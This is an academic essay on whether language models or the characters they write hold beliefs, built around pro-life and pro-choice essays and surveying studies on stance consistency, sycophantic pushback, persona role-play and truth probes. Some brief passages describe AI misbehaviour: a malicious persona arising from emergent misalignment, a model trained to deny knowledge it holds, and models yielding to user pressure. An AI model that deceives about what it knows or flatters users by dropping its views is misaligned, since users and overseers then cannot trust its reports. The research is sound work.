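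Their other reason is that a network's output outside the chat format makes no psychological sense. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated them as part of a programming notebook and filled in the rest of the file. This suggests that the network has no standing wish to be helpful when there is no Assistant for it to write. It is weaker evidence that the network has no beliefs, since completing the file correctly requires a fair amount of information about notebooks. An interpretationist could reply that beliefs explain behavior only together with desires, so a network without desires can't have beliefs either. This argument seems better, although it depends more heavily on interpretationism.

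Even if Keeling and Street are right about many characters, their argument applies poorly to the two abortion essays. They doubt that a model told only "You are a pirate" produces a character with a mind, because the instruction and the model's tendency to continue text can explain the pirate talk. A pro-life writer prompted by one sentence about abortion seems similar to that pirate. They also hold that a character's mind exists only in an interaction with a user or another model, and a base model finishing an essay isn't interacting with anyone. Their argument would apply better to a character who has spent an hour telling a user about her work at a clinic, remembers his objections, and lets her view of abortion affect what she says about other things.

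Beckmann and Butlin are also reluctant to count every character. They distinguish roles from personas, which are stable profiles that a model tends to fall into and is slow to leave. Their clearest example of a persona is the Assistant. Another is the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment, because training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous sports seem to produce the same character. They think Charles Darwin is a role that a model can play, not a persona. A pro-life columnist would presumably be a role too. They accept that the evidence is limited. The only study to map the space of characters in this way used 275 roles and three fairly small models.

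### The conversation

Chalmers thinks that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he wants this entity to really process our messages, last through the conversation, and form a single system. He also wants its apparent beliefs and desires to be coherent, and wants it to really have the (quasi-)beliefs it seems to have. The model as a whole behaves too differently across conversations to be coherent in this way, so Chalmers chooses what he calls the thread, a series of runs of one or more models, each continuing the same conversation where the last left off. On this view, our two conversations are two threads, each with one belief about abortion.

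He compares threads with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. At the office, a worker doesn't know whether she has children. She could come to believe things there that she doesn't believe at home, although she has only one brain.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein also thinks we should assign beliefs roughly conversation by conversation. He suspects that much talk about role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. If we stop looking for that, the pro-life and pro-choice conversations are no more puzzling than two people who disagree.

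Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, objects that nothing lasts through a conversation except the transcript. Different machines may handle successive messages, so he calls a lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that stored intermediate results also connect one step to the next. The network stores these results for every token and uses them again when it predicts later tokens. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these connections (8 in each of 80 layers for each earlier token).

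Some of a language model's internal states represent plans for text it has not yet written. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it wrote the line's first word. If another copy of the same network takes over the conversation, it rebuilds nearly the same internal states from the transcript, but a different model might plan to use "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model brings a new mind into the conversation, whereas Chalmers thinks the same thread continues. A change of model makes little difference to a character such as a pro-life writer who has already stated her opinion, because any competent model would find that opinion in the transcript and continue from it.

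A belief can be real even if it ends with the chat. A cyclist who thinks for two seconds that a car is about to pull out really believes it, and would have believed it even if the car had then hit her. A conversation thread can get short-lived beliefs in an ordinary way. If you tell an assistant that your flight leaves at nine, it can use this to plan your morning, and it will change the plan if you correct the time.

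Opinions about abortion are a harder case. Suppose we generate 500 continuations of a neutral opening, and 300 turn out pro-choice and 200 pro-life. If each thread is a believer, we have made 500 believers who share every memory up to the point where their random draws differed. This is strange, but we could accept it. However, none of the threads learned anything about abortion that the others didn't, so their opinions are less like the belief about the flight.

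Threads also fit some texts badly. Suppose a base model writes the script of a debate between a pro-life speaker, Anna, and a pro-choice speaker, Beth. There is one context, and so one thread, but Anna and Beth contradict each other throughout. If we say that the thread has no opinion and only produces lines for both women, we could say the same about a thread that produces lines for only one. If we say instead that Anna and Beth are the believers, we are again attributing beliefs to characters. Chalmers's proposal works better for assistants, whose replies normally come from one speaker.

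An assistant's character can change too, as when a long conversation about its inner life leads it to claim that it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin discuss whether to say that one mind has changed or that a new mind has replaced the old one. Most people would say that Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, still had the same mind. One reason to say the same of the assistant is that the new character can still draw on everything the old one said and planned, much as Gage kept his memories.

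### The network, with its beliefs in fragments

If the network is the believer, it seems to believe both that abortion is wrong and that it isn't. Some philosophers think people can be in a similar position. David Lewis once had inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad. He thought his beliefs had been in fragments, with different fragments guiding him on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view, on which a person can have several separate belief states, each consistent in itself. She may believe one thing in one state and something else in another without ever putting the two together.

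The division of beliefs into fragments explains how somebody can have inconsistent beliefs and still reason sensibly. In standard logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, so a single store containing both "Abortion is wrong" and "Abortion is not wrong" would imply that polar bears live in Hawaii. People with inconsistent beliefs don't draw such conclusions, and neither does GPT, which argues from a separate set of premises in each essay. Someone who thinks the network is the believer could say that its beliefs about abortion are in fragments too.

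When Lewis noticed the conflict, however, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast. His fragments belonged to one believer partly because he could compare them and correct them. If we paste both essays into one context, GPT may well continue by saying that the writers disagree. But the weights stay the same, and the next two users will get the same two essays. (People also have conflicts they never notice, so this doesn't show that GPT has no fragments.)

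A worse problem is that GPT would need too many fragments. It can write as a believer in a flat earth, as a joker who says polar bears live in Hawaii, and as Darth Vader. If fluent writing were enough for a fragment of belief, the network would believe almost everything anyone has ever written. Lewis's fragments, by contrast, agreed about nearly everything, and he used all of them to find his way around the same town. A defender of fragmentation has to explain why the pro-life essay comes from a fragment of belief while the polar bear passage is only role-play.

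Beckmann and Butlin consider a more limited proposal, on which all conversations with one persona in one model involve the same mind. They compare it with the series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs many copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once and wipes their memories every day. If two users credibly tell the same persona inconsistent things about some recent event, this mind may believe both. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this very troubling, since a person can also believe different things at different times because of different experiences. That reply works when the users have given the model different evidence, but not for the two abortion essays, where the openings only assigned it different sides.

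### What stays the same when the character changes

One way to separate the network's own beliefs from those of the characters it writes would be to look for claims it relies on regardless of the character. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed this herself. If she believed it, we would expect her other characters to make the same mistake. Marks and colleagues think that an assistant probably miscounts the letter R in "strawberry" for a similar reason, because the network doesn't have the right answer for the Assistant character to give.

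A character can also know less than the network. In another of their examples, a network can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob isn't lying, because he doesn't know the results, but they are still in the weights and the network can use them when it writes as Alice. On the character view, nobody in the conversation with Bob believes anything about who won, whereas on the belief view the network may well do so, even while it writes as a character who doesn't know.

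These examples are imaginary, but there is some evidence that real models keep track of facts even when they change roles. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that playing a character changes what a model internally represents as true much less than emergent misalignment does.

Post-training can also create tendencies that appear outside the Assistant's own lines. In the coin-toss test, Claude favored the outcome that led to a harmless task even when it was predicting the user's words. When Marks and colleagues gave it the title and first step of some instructions for making anthrax, without any chat formatting, it always changed the subject instead of writing the second step. Both results concern preferences rather than beliefs. Marks and colleagues think the network may have acquired preferences of its own, but it is also possible that the Assistant's traits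 affect whatever else the network writes.

The two abortion writers also rely on some of the same facts, such as the Supreme Court's decision to overrule *Roe v. Wade*. The network could plausibly believe these shared facts. The essays don't support saying the same about the claim that abortion is wrong, because one writer relies on it and the other argues against it.

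## What each view predicts, and how consistent models' stances are

Every account of GPT predicts the two abortion essays, so we can't use them to tell whether GPT, or a character it writes as, has a belief about abortion. If GPT only continues text, a pro-life opening makes a pro-life essay likely. If GPT believes that abortion is permissible, it can still write that essay, as a debating coach could. It could also write the essay if it had considered the question and suspended judgement, like the undecided reporter. And if beliefs belong to characters, the two openings produce two characters who disagree.

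These hypotheses make different predictions about what else a model will do. The table lists these predictions for a contested question, such as whether abortion is wrong.

| Test | Continuation only | Stable belief, plus skill at arguing against it | Suspended judgement | Belief held by the character in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral question, asked 100 times | Mixed answers, roughly as writers on the issue are divided | The same answer nearly every time | Nearly always declines to take a side | The same answer from the same character; mixed answers if the question could bring in several |
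| Paraphrase | Answers change if different people tend to use the new wording | No change | Still declines | No change, unless the wording suggests another character |
| Change of language | Answers move toward what people write in that language | No change | Still declines | No change if the same character speaks both languages |
| Quality of the two essays | Better on the side with better essays in the training text | Both good, perhaps better on the side it believes | About equal | About equal if a committed character writes each |
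| Related questions | Answers fit together within a text, but not across texts | Answers fit together across texts | Declines wherever the answer depends on the disputed claim | Answers fit together wherever the same character appears |
| Pushback | Gives in where people in such conversations usually do | Holds firm unless the user has a good new argument | Declines whichever way the user pushes | A stubborn columnist holds firm, and an assistant eager to please gives in |
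| Stance after writing one side | Moves toward the essay, whoever wrote it | Little change if the user assigned the side | Still declines | Little change, unless the essay has brought in a new character |

These predictions are rough. A model that only continues text would also answer consistently where nearly all writers agree, as they do about slavery, so consistent answers are evidence of belief mainly where writers disagree. The belief view doesn't require perfect consistency, because people with real opinions sometimes contradict themselves, as the volunteers with the reversed survey did. And because an assistant is itself a character, the belief view and the character view predict nearly the same behavior unless someone asks it to play another one.

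Comparing the essays is probably the weakest test. If GPT wrote a better pro-choice essay than a pro-life one, it might be pro-choice, or its training text might just contain better pro-choice essays.

### Fifty-two yeses or a hundred refusals

Suppose we ask a model whether abortion is wrong in 100 separate conversations, and it answers yes 52 times and no 48 times. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about three times in four. A person who was 50 percent sure would instead say every time that she was unsure. The split suggests that the model has no stance, although someone who holds the character view could say that the model produced 52 characters who think abortion is wrong and 48 who don't.

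Suppose another model replies all 100 times that thoughtful people disagree about abortion and that it won't take a side. This model is consistent. It may have suspended judgement, or its refusals may only come from a developer's rule against answering. To find out, we could check whether it can explain what makes the question hard, and whether it avoids assuming an answer in other tasks, such as grading students' essays on abortion. Gemma's refusals in Timoneda's study fit either explanation.

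Experimenters can easily erase the difference between these two models. If they allow only a yes or a no, the model that has suspended judgement has to pick one, and it may well produce a 52–48 split too. A low temperature, by contrast, exaggerates small preferences. At a temperature of 0.1, a model whose probabilities for yes and no are 52 and 48 percent says yes about 69 percent of the time. If they are 60 and 40 percent, it says yes about 98 percent of the time, which looks like a firm opinion.

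In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where the two ends meant strong preferences for opposite options. When sampled 20 times per dilemma at a temperature of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 98 percent of the time on average. Its usual answers were spread evenly over the scale, so it wasn't simply choosing the midpoint. DeepSeek-V3.2, the least confident of the eight models, gave its most likely answer a probability of about 69 percent.

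People disagree on these questions, so a model that mirrored the spread of human opinion should have answered less uniformly than Claude did. Claude's answers fit a stable belief or a stable character better. But G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements suggest that post-training can concentrate a model's next-token probabilities on far fewer options whatever the subject, so some of this uniformity may have nothing to do with moral views.

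### Rewording the question and adding arguments

A model might give the same answer 100 times to one wording and the opposite answer to another. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, from women's rights to the ownership of Crimea. They first asked each question directly. Then they tried four changes:

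- They added a short argument against the side the model had taken.
- They added a short argument for each side.
- They turned the question around, for example by asking whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified" in attacking Ukraine.
- They translated the question into the languages of the countries involved.

Each version of a question had three wordings, and the majority answer counted as the model's stance.

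In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. If the models had chosen sides at random, fewer than 20 combinations would have stayed the same in every test. Mistral-7B, a small model, changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, while GPT-5 changed on nine and Grok-3-mini on five. Opposing arguments of about a sentence each were alone enough to change Mistral's stance on 14 issues.

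The continuation view describes Mistral well, but it is harder to say what the steadier models show. All nine models' majority answer was that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was not justified, and none of the four changes altered it, although two models gave the opposite answer to at least one of the direct wordings. If the training text leans heavily toward that answer, a model that only continues text would give it too. A steady answer is better evidence of belief when other models disagree with it. For example, Grok-3-mini always answered that demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, while four other models initially said they hadn't. GPT-5 initially agreed with Grok-3-mini but switched after reading a brief counterargument.

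DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea under every kind of prompt. It may believe that position, but training it to give a fixed answer on those subjects would produce the same result.

The format of the questions also limits what we can conclude. Many prompts ended with two options, such as "[Russia, Ukraine]", which left a model that had suspended judgement no natural way to answer neutrally. Only one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, came out as neutral on any issue when asked directly. The issue was the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, and all four changes to the prompt moved the model away from neutral. Even before those changes, at least one of the three direct wordings had produced a different answer from the other two, so the model was probably closer to the 52–48 split than to a hundred refusals.

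Some of the apparent reversals may not be reversals. One pair of questions asked whether the Palestinians were entitled to their land and whether the Israelis were entitled to theirs. Alali and colleagues treat a yes to both as taking opposite sides, but many people would answer yes to both without contradicting themselves.

### Changing the language

Some of the clearest evidence against stable beliefs comes from asking models the same question in different languages. Seven of the issues in Alali and colleagues' study involved countries with different languages, and in 36.7 percent of these cases the model took opposite sides in the two languages. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece when asked in Greek about certain islands in the Aegean, but supported Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

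Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda found a similar pattern on abortion. As Notes from Poland (2025) reports, they gave GPT models openings such as "A woman who has an abortion is" in several languages. GPT-3.5 was 23 percent more likely to give a liberal completion in Swedish than in Polish. It more often described the woman as "in control of her body and health" in Swedish and as a murderer or a monster in Polish. The English completions fell in between. In a Pew survey of ten European countries, Poland had the largest share of people who wanted abortion to be illegal (36 percent) and Sweden had the smallest (4 percent).

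The continuation view predicts this, since most Polish text comes from Poland and most Swedish text from Sweden. Walker and Timoneda give the same explanation. A person who thinks abortion is permissible would still think so when speaking Polish.

However, a prompt to finish a sentence isn't a request for the model's opinion. A person given the same task in a language class might write whatever a typical speaker of that language would say. On the character view, the model plays a Polish speaker when the sentence begins in Polish and a Swedish speaker when it begins in Swedish, and each character has her own opinion. That could reasonably explain GPT-3.5's completions, but it is less convincing for an assistant that presents itself as the same character in every language.

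Another possibility, when the prompt is a direct question, is that the model defers to the user. A model that receives a question in Turkish can infer that the user is probably Turkish and give the answer she is likely to want. We could test this by writing in Turkish and mentioning that the user is Greek. A model that defers to the user should then favor Greece, while one that mostly draws on what people write in Turkish should still tend to favor Türkiye.

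### Assigning a character

The character view predicts that a model's answers will be steady while it plays one character and will change when it plays another. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured both. They had 15 models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, based on a short description of the character. Each model rated every item from 0 to 5 ten times per character.

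Costa and colleagues call the steadiness of a model's answers robustness ($R$) and the effect of changing the character susceptibility ($S$):

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30} \tau_q$$

$\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that the model gives to one item as one character, averaged over all items and characters. $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the 100 characters' average ratings of item $q$, where each average is taken over that character's ten ratings.

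Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, so its ratings typically varied by less than a hundredth of a point when it answered the same item repeatedly as the same character. The least robust models, including Grok 4, scored about 3.3, and their ratings varied by about 0.3 points. Susceptibility differed much less between models, from about 0.66 to 1.04 points. So for every model, changing the character moved the ratings at least twice as much as repeating the item did.

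The character view predicts these results, but they don't count against the other views. Costa and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was role-playing, so a model with firm moral beliefs of its own would also have answered as the character. A model that only continues text would have done the same, because the character's description was part of its context. They also used a temperature of 0.1, which makes any model look more consistent than it would in ordinary use.

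In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models into stories without telling them what sort of person to be. In one story, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the model is eventually on a list of suspects. Each of the 20 stories had four stages, which pressed the model harder and harder to take a side. Other models then scored how committed each response was, from 0 to 5, and its political lean, from −100 (completely conservative) to 100 (completely liberal).

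The average commitment score was 3.08 when the researchers asked for a model's views directly and 4.47 during the stories. Meanwhile, the political lean hardly changed. Between the first stage and the last it moved by 0.61 points on average, and no model moved by more than 8.5. (Most models scored as moderately liberal, but the judges also gave about 15 points to a response that the researchers had written to be balanced.)

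These models seem to have had steady values and needed only some encouragement to act on them. The continuation view can also explain the scores, because a text that has started to favor one side tends to keep favoring it. The lean is also an average over 20 stories, so opposite changes on different issues could cancel out. The higher commitment isn't very surprising, since the prompts include questions about what is "non-negotiable" for the model and what it has sacrificed.

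A more informative test would restart each story many times and check whether the model always ended up on the same side. Khetan and Khetan did a related test by paraphrasing the stories, and the judges' scores varied more between paraphrases in the later stages. Small differences in wording seem to have had larger effects as the story went on, which fits the continuation view better than a stable belief. Khetan and Khetan accept that they can't fully separate a model's own values from those of the character it is playing.

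### Pushback on moral questions

Models often give in when a user pushes them, as Wu found when an experimenter pressed them to change a choice. This might suggest they agree with whatever they read last. Wang and Koch tested this by reminding each model of its answer to a dilemma and then showing it an argument for a different position on the seven-point scale.

When the argument was for a position at most two steps away, the models' average answers moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward it, compared with 7 to 24 percent when the position was four or more steps away. An argument for a position two steps away therefore shifted the answer by 0.6 to 1 step, and one for a position four steps away shifted it by about 0.3 to 1 step. If the models had only been agreeing with the last thing they read, the argument for the more distant position should have moved them about twice as far. In 157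 trials with positions four or more steps away, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the suggested position. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to shift more when the position was distant.

To check whether the arguments for distant positions were just worse, Wang and Koch had another model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Accounting for these ratings made little difference. They also tried a small set of yes-or-no factual questions on four of the models. Three showed no clear effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't change its position at all.

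That is some evidence against simple deference, and it fits the idea that these models have moral views which they will adjust but not abandon. But psychologists have long known that people also accept opinions close to their own more readily than distant ones, and Wang and Koch expected models to do the same partly because they learn from human text. A model that predicts how a person would continue the conversation should therefore show this pattern without having a view itself.

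Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with stable beliefs. Wang and Koch invented an earlier answer and attributed it to the model, the user or another AI. The models generally moved further toward the invented answer when it was attributed to them. Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar effect with arguments for wrong answers. A model with a settled view of the dilemma would have had good reason to doubt that it had ever given the invented answer. The continuation view can explain the shift, because speakers usually repeat what they have said before. On the character view, the attribution gives the model information about the character it is playing.

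Wang and Koch also had a model discuss a dilemma with three copies of itself, each assigned a position. The more capable models tended to resist a majority but yield when all three copies disagreed with them. Here too the models resembled people, who find it much easier to hold out against a group if they have one ally.

### Debating and reading

Pushback usually takes only a few sentences. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read at length, and then asked the question again.

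After debates in which two models argued opposite sides for up to ten rounds, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 percent. When one model tried to persuade the other with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent and Claude 27.2 percent. Some of these changes aren't straightforwardly changes of belief, because only half of the questions were moral dilemmas. The other half were requests that one model would accept and another would refuse, so the debates were partly about what an assistant should do for a user. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which different models often disagree.

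The reading experiment used 51 political survey questions, including some on legal access to abortion. The models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors. Grok 4 then changed 27.2 percent of its answers, GPT-5 13.5 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, 6.7 percent. These averages cover all 51 questions, so they don't show how much the answers about abortion changed. When the models did their own research online instead, they changed fewer answers, between 1.7 and 10.8 percent.

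Random variation could account for some of the smaller changes. If a model says "support" with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it said before, the chance that two answers differ is $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 90 percent, two answers will differ 18 percent of the time even if the model reads nothing in between. But random variation wouldn't explain why the answers tended to move toward the politics of the author whose text the model had read. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models started out fairly progressive and had more room to move the other way.

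A reasonable person might change her mind after reading an 80,000-word book if it contained good arguments, so changing one's mind this way isn't a sign of having no beliefs. Geng and colleagues therefore hid the sentences in the texts that were most relevant to a survey question and checked whether the models still changed their answers. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers on a selected set of questions, and it still changed 90 percent when the 200 most relevant sentences were hidden. If a person changed her mind about abortion after reading a long conservative book with nearly everything about abortion cut out, we would suspect that she had picked up the book's general outlook or wanted to fit in with whoever gave it to her.

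This favors the continuation view, and perhaps the character view if the book led the model to take on a more conservative character. It isn't decisive, because the 50 most relevant sentences, though not necessary, were also enough on their own to change 90 percent of Grok's answers. A principle from another part of the book could also give someone a reason to change her view of abortion. And a model might infer the user's views from a long conservative text and adjust its answers to match them.

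Geng and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their new answers. They gave the models tasks in which some actions suited one stance better than another, such as booking a vegan restaurant for someone who supports veganism. If a model had really changed its mind, its answers and actions should have changed together, but they did so only in part. After the debates, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its answers and 40.6 percent of its actions, while Claude had changed 24.9 percent of its answers and 40 percent of its actions. During one-sided persuasion, answers tended to change in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

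A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel could compare this mixture to Geraldine's attitude to her son's smoking. It would be misleading to say that she firmly believes he doesn't smoke, or that these models have firmly changed their minds.

### After writing one side

The abortion example raises the more specific question of whether a model becomes more pro-life when its context contains a pro-life essay it has just written. A debating coach wouldn't expect to become more pro-life because someone had assigned her that side.

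Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this with GPT-4o and essays about Vladimir Putin. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. The researchers then told GPT-4o they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. GPT-4o rated him on four seven-point scales.

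The essay made a large difference all the same. The gap between the average ratings after a positive essay and after a negative one was almost four times the typical spread within each group. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one. (In pilot tests, its ratings also seemed to vary from day to day and from account to account, so they weren't very stable to begin with. The researchers ran the three kinds of essay together to keep this from affecting the comparison.)

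If GPT-4o had a stable belief about Putin, writing an essay about him shouldn't have changed its rating of him, particularly after an instruction to set the essay aside. Lehr and colleagues mention a simple explanation, which they call a context window effect. The essay is still in the context when GPT-4o rates Putin, and positive text tends to lead to more positive text.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, give some independent support for such an effect. They tested 26 models, partly with questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions. In one prompt, a statement about not wanting immigrants as neighbors comes before an unrelated question about the importance of family. A sentence generally became more probable as an answer if it had already appeared in the prompt, even when it answered a different question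 or was false. The effect was weaker in larger models. These results show that text in the context can influence an answer without giving any reason for it. They don't fully explain the ratings of Putin, because repeating a sentence isn't the same as agreeing with it.

Lehr and colleagues thought there was more to explain, and ran a second study with 900 conversations. In some, they ordered GPT-4o to write a positive or a negative essay. In others, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Psychologists who study cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views, say that people change their attitudes more if they think they chose what they did. GPT-4o's ratings followed the same pattern. The gap between its ratings after positive and negative essays was 3.2 times the typical spread when it had no choice and 4.2 times when it had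 an apparent choice. Differences in the quality of the essays didn't explain this, judging by another model's ratings of them.

Lehr and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self. They argue that a context window effect wouldn't depend on whether GPT-4o had a choice. They don't claim that the model is conscious or feels any discomfort, and they think it is probably mimicking people.

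That argument seems hasty, because the prompt about choosing is also part of the context and contains information about the writer. Somebody who chooses to write in praise of Putin is more likely to admire him than somebody who is ordered to. A model predicting what the writer will say next should therefore rate Putin higher when the writer had a choice. The formula for guessing the author predicts this effect even if the model has no sense of self and no belief about Putin. On the character view, the choice gives the model more information about the character it is playing, and the character may then really hold the opinion.

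Cummins and colleagues criticized the study in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reporting that an essay's tone affects GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o wrote it. If so, the change doesn't depend on a conflict between the model's attitudes and its behavior. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they had claimed only mimicry, and that new data invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence. The two sides disagree about whether writing the essay has any effect beyond that of reading it. GPT-4o's ratings changed either way, so neither result would support the hypothesis that it had a stable belief about Putin.

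The comparison with people is also less secure now. Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment with the boring knobs was an early version of this method, in which researchers get people to act against their views and then measure their attitudes. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, describes a recent attempt to reproduce the effect with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *When Replication Fails*, call it a failed replication and discuss possible reasons. That also weakens the support Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw from the 1959 result. Lehr and colleagues say that GPT-4o's shifts were far larger than those in earlier human studies, and that such a large change without any choice is unusual in people. If people show the effect only weakly, GPT-4o's shifts probably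 depend a good deal on how it uses its context.

If the experiment were repeated with abortion as the topic, it would need to separate the effect of writing an essay from that of reading it, and let the model decline to answer. The model would write a pro-life essay assigned by the user, read the same essay under a stranger's name, or write about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. We would then ask whether abortion is wrong, and accept "I don't take a side" as an answer. A model that only continues text should give more pro-life answers after writing or reading the essay. A model with a settled belief should give much the same answer in all three cases, unless the essay contained an argument it hadn't considered. A model that had suspended judgement should decline every time, but so should a model with a rule against answering. To tell these two apart, we would have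 to check what the model assumed about abortion in other tasks.

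## What has been found inside models

Behavioral results such as GPT-4o's ratings of Putin can often be explained about equally well by a weakly held belief, a change of character or plain text continuation. A representationalist hopes to distinguish these explanations by looking inside the network as it produces text. Researchers can record every number that an open model computes, but they still have to work out what those numbers represent.

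### Linear probes

As a model reads a text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe turns this list into a single score:

$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of the probe's weights (not the model's), and $b$ is a constant. A truth probe labels a statement true if its score is above zero.

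Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the probe had $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. A statement with the vector $(2, 1)$ would score $3 - 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the probe would label it true. A statement with the vector $(0.5, 2)$ would score $-1.75$, so the probe would label it false. Many probes also convert the score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 82 percent for the first statement and 15 percent for the second.

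To find $w$ and $b$, researchers run the model on statements they already know to be true or false, record an activation vector for each, and adjust the probe until its scores match the labels. Then they test the probe on new statements. Its only input is the activation vectors, so if it classifies the new statements accurately, the vectors must contain information that separates true statements from false ones.

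However, the model may not use that information. An activation vector carries many traces of the text that produced it. A probe might learn to tell British writers from American ones by traces of their spelling, even if the model did not use those traces to predict what the writer would say about abortion.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this problem to philosophical theories of what makes a state represent something. Some theories are based on information: a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats around. Others are based on use, meaning what the state goes on to cause. A successful probe is evidence of information. To get evidence of use, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes to match, as they did with the squares of the Othello board.

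Even a state that the model uses may fall well short of a belief. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues, who located the part of the model GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then changed it so that the model said "Rome". The change affected more than that one sentence, since the altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably give both answers.

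### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should know. The computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this requirement, with over 80 percent accuracy on a set of common facts, but none of their statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Some extra training on other negated sentences didn't fix this.

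To be coherent, a model's state must treat sentences with the same meaning alike, and must not mark both a claim and its denial as true. If it marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false, we wouldn't know what the model believed about the two numbers. Coherence should also extend to combinations of claims.

A state is uniform if it works the same way across subjects. A direction in the activations that separated true from false claims about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that real models lack this uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative statements. Such a model might still track what is true piecemeal, but it wouldn't have a single belief-like state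 that researchers could read.

Finally, the model has to use the state in producing text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model still recommends the umbrella for keeping dry, the state seems not to have affected its advice.

We can't test accuracy on the claim that abortion is wrong, because there is no agreed answer. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from the test for the same reason. But if a probe shows uniformity by working for geography, medicine, law and history, we might also trust it on a disputed subject, where we could learn something new from it. This is the main attraction of truth probes for the abortion example, but it holds only if the probe has found truth and not something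 that usually goes with it.

The four conditions also leave open how stable a belief must be. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a single text, but they don't propose a rule. So a state might meet all four conditions both when GPT writes the pro-life essay and when it writes the pro-choice one, even if the two readings are opposite.

### What a truth probe might be reading

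In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for a model's beliefs without labeling statements as true or false. If a model represents truth coherently, some direction in its activations should give opposite readings to a claim and its negation, and researchers can search for that direction.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method in 2023, along with Azaria and Mitchell's, and found that it also failed on sentences containing negations. They argued that too many things besides truth are coherent. For example, what most Westerners believe is roughly coherent, and so is what is both true and easy to check online. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument that year.

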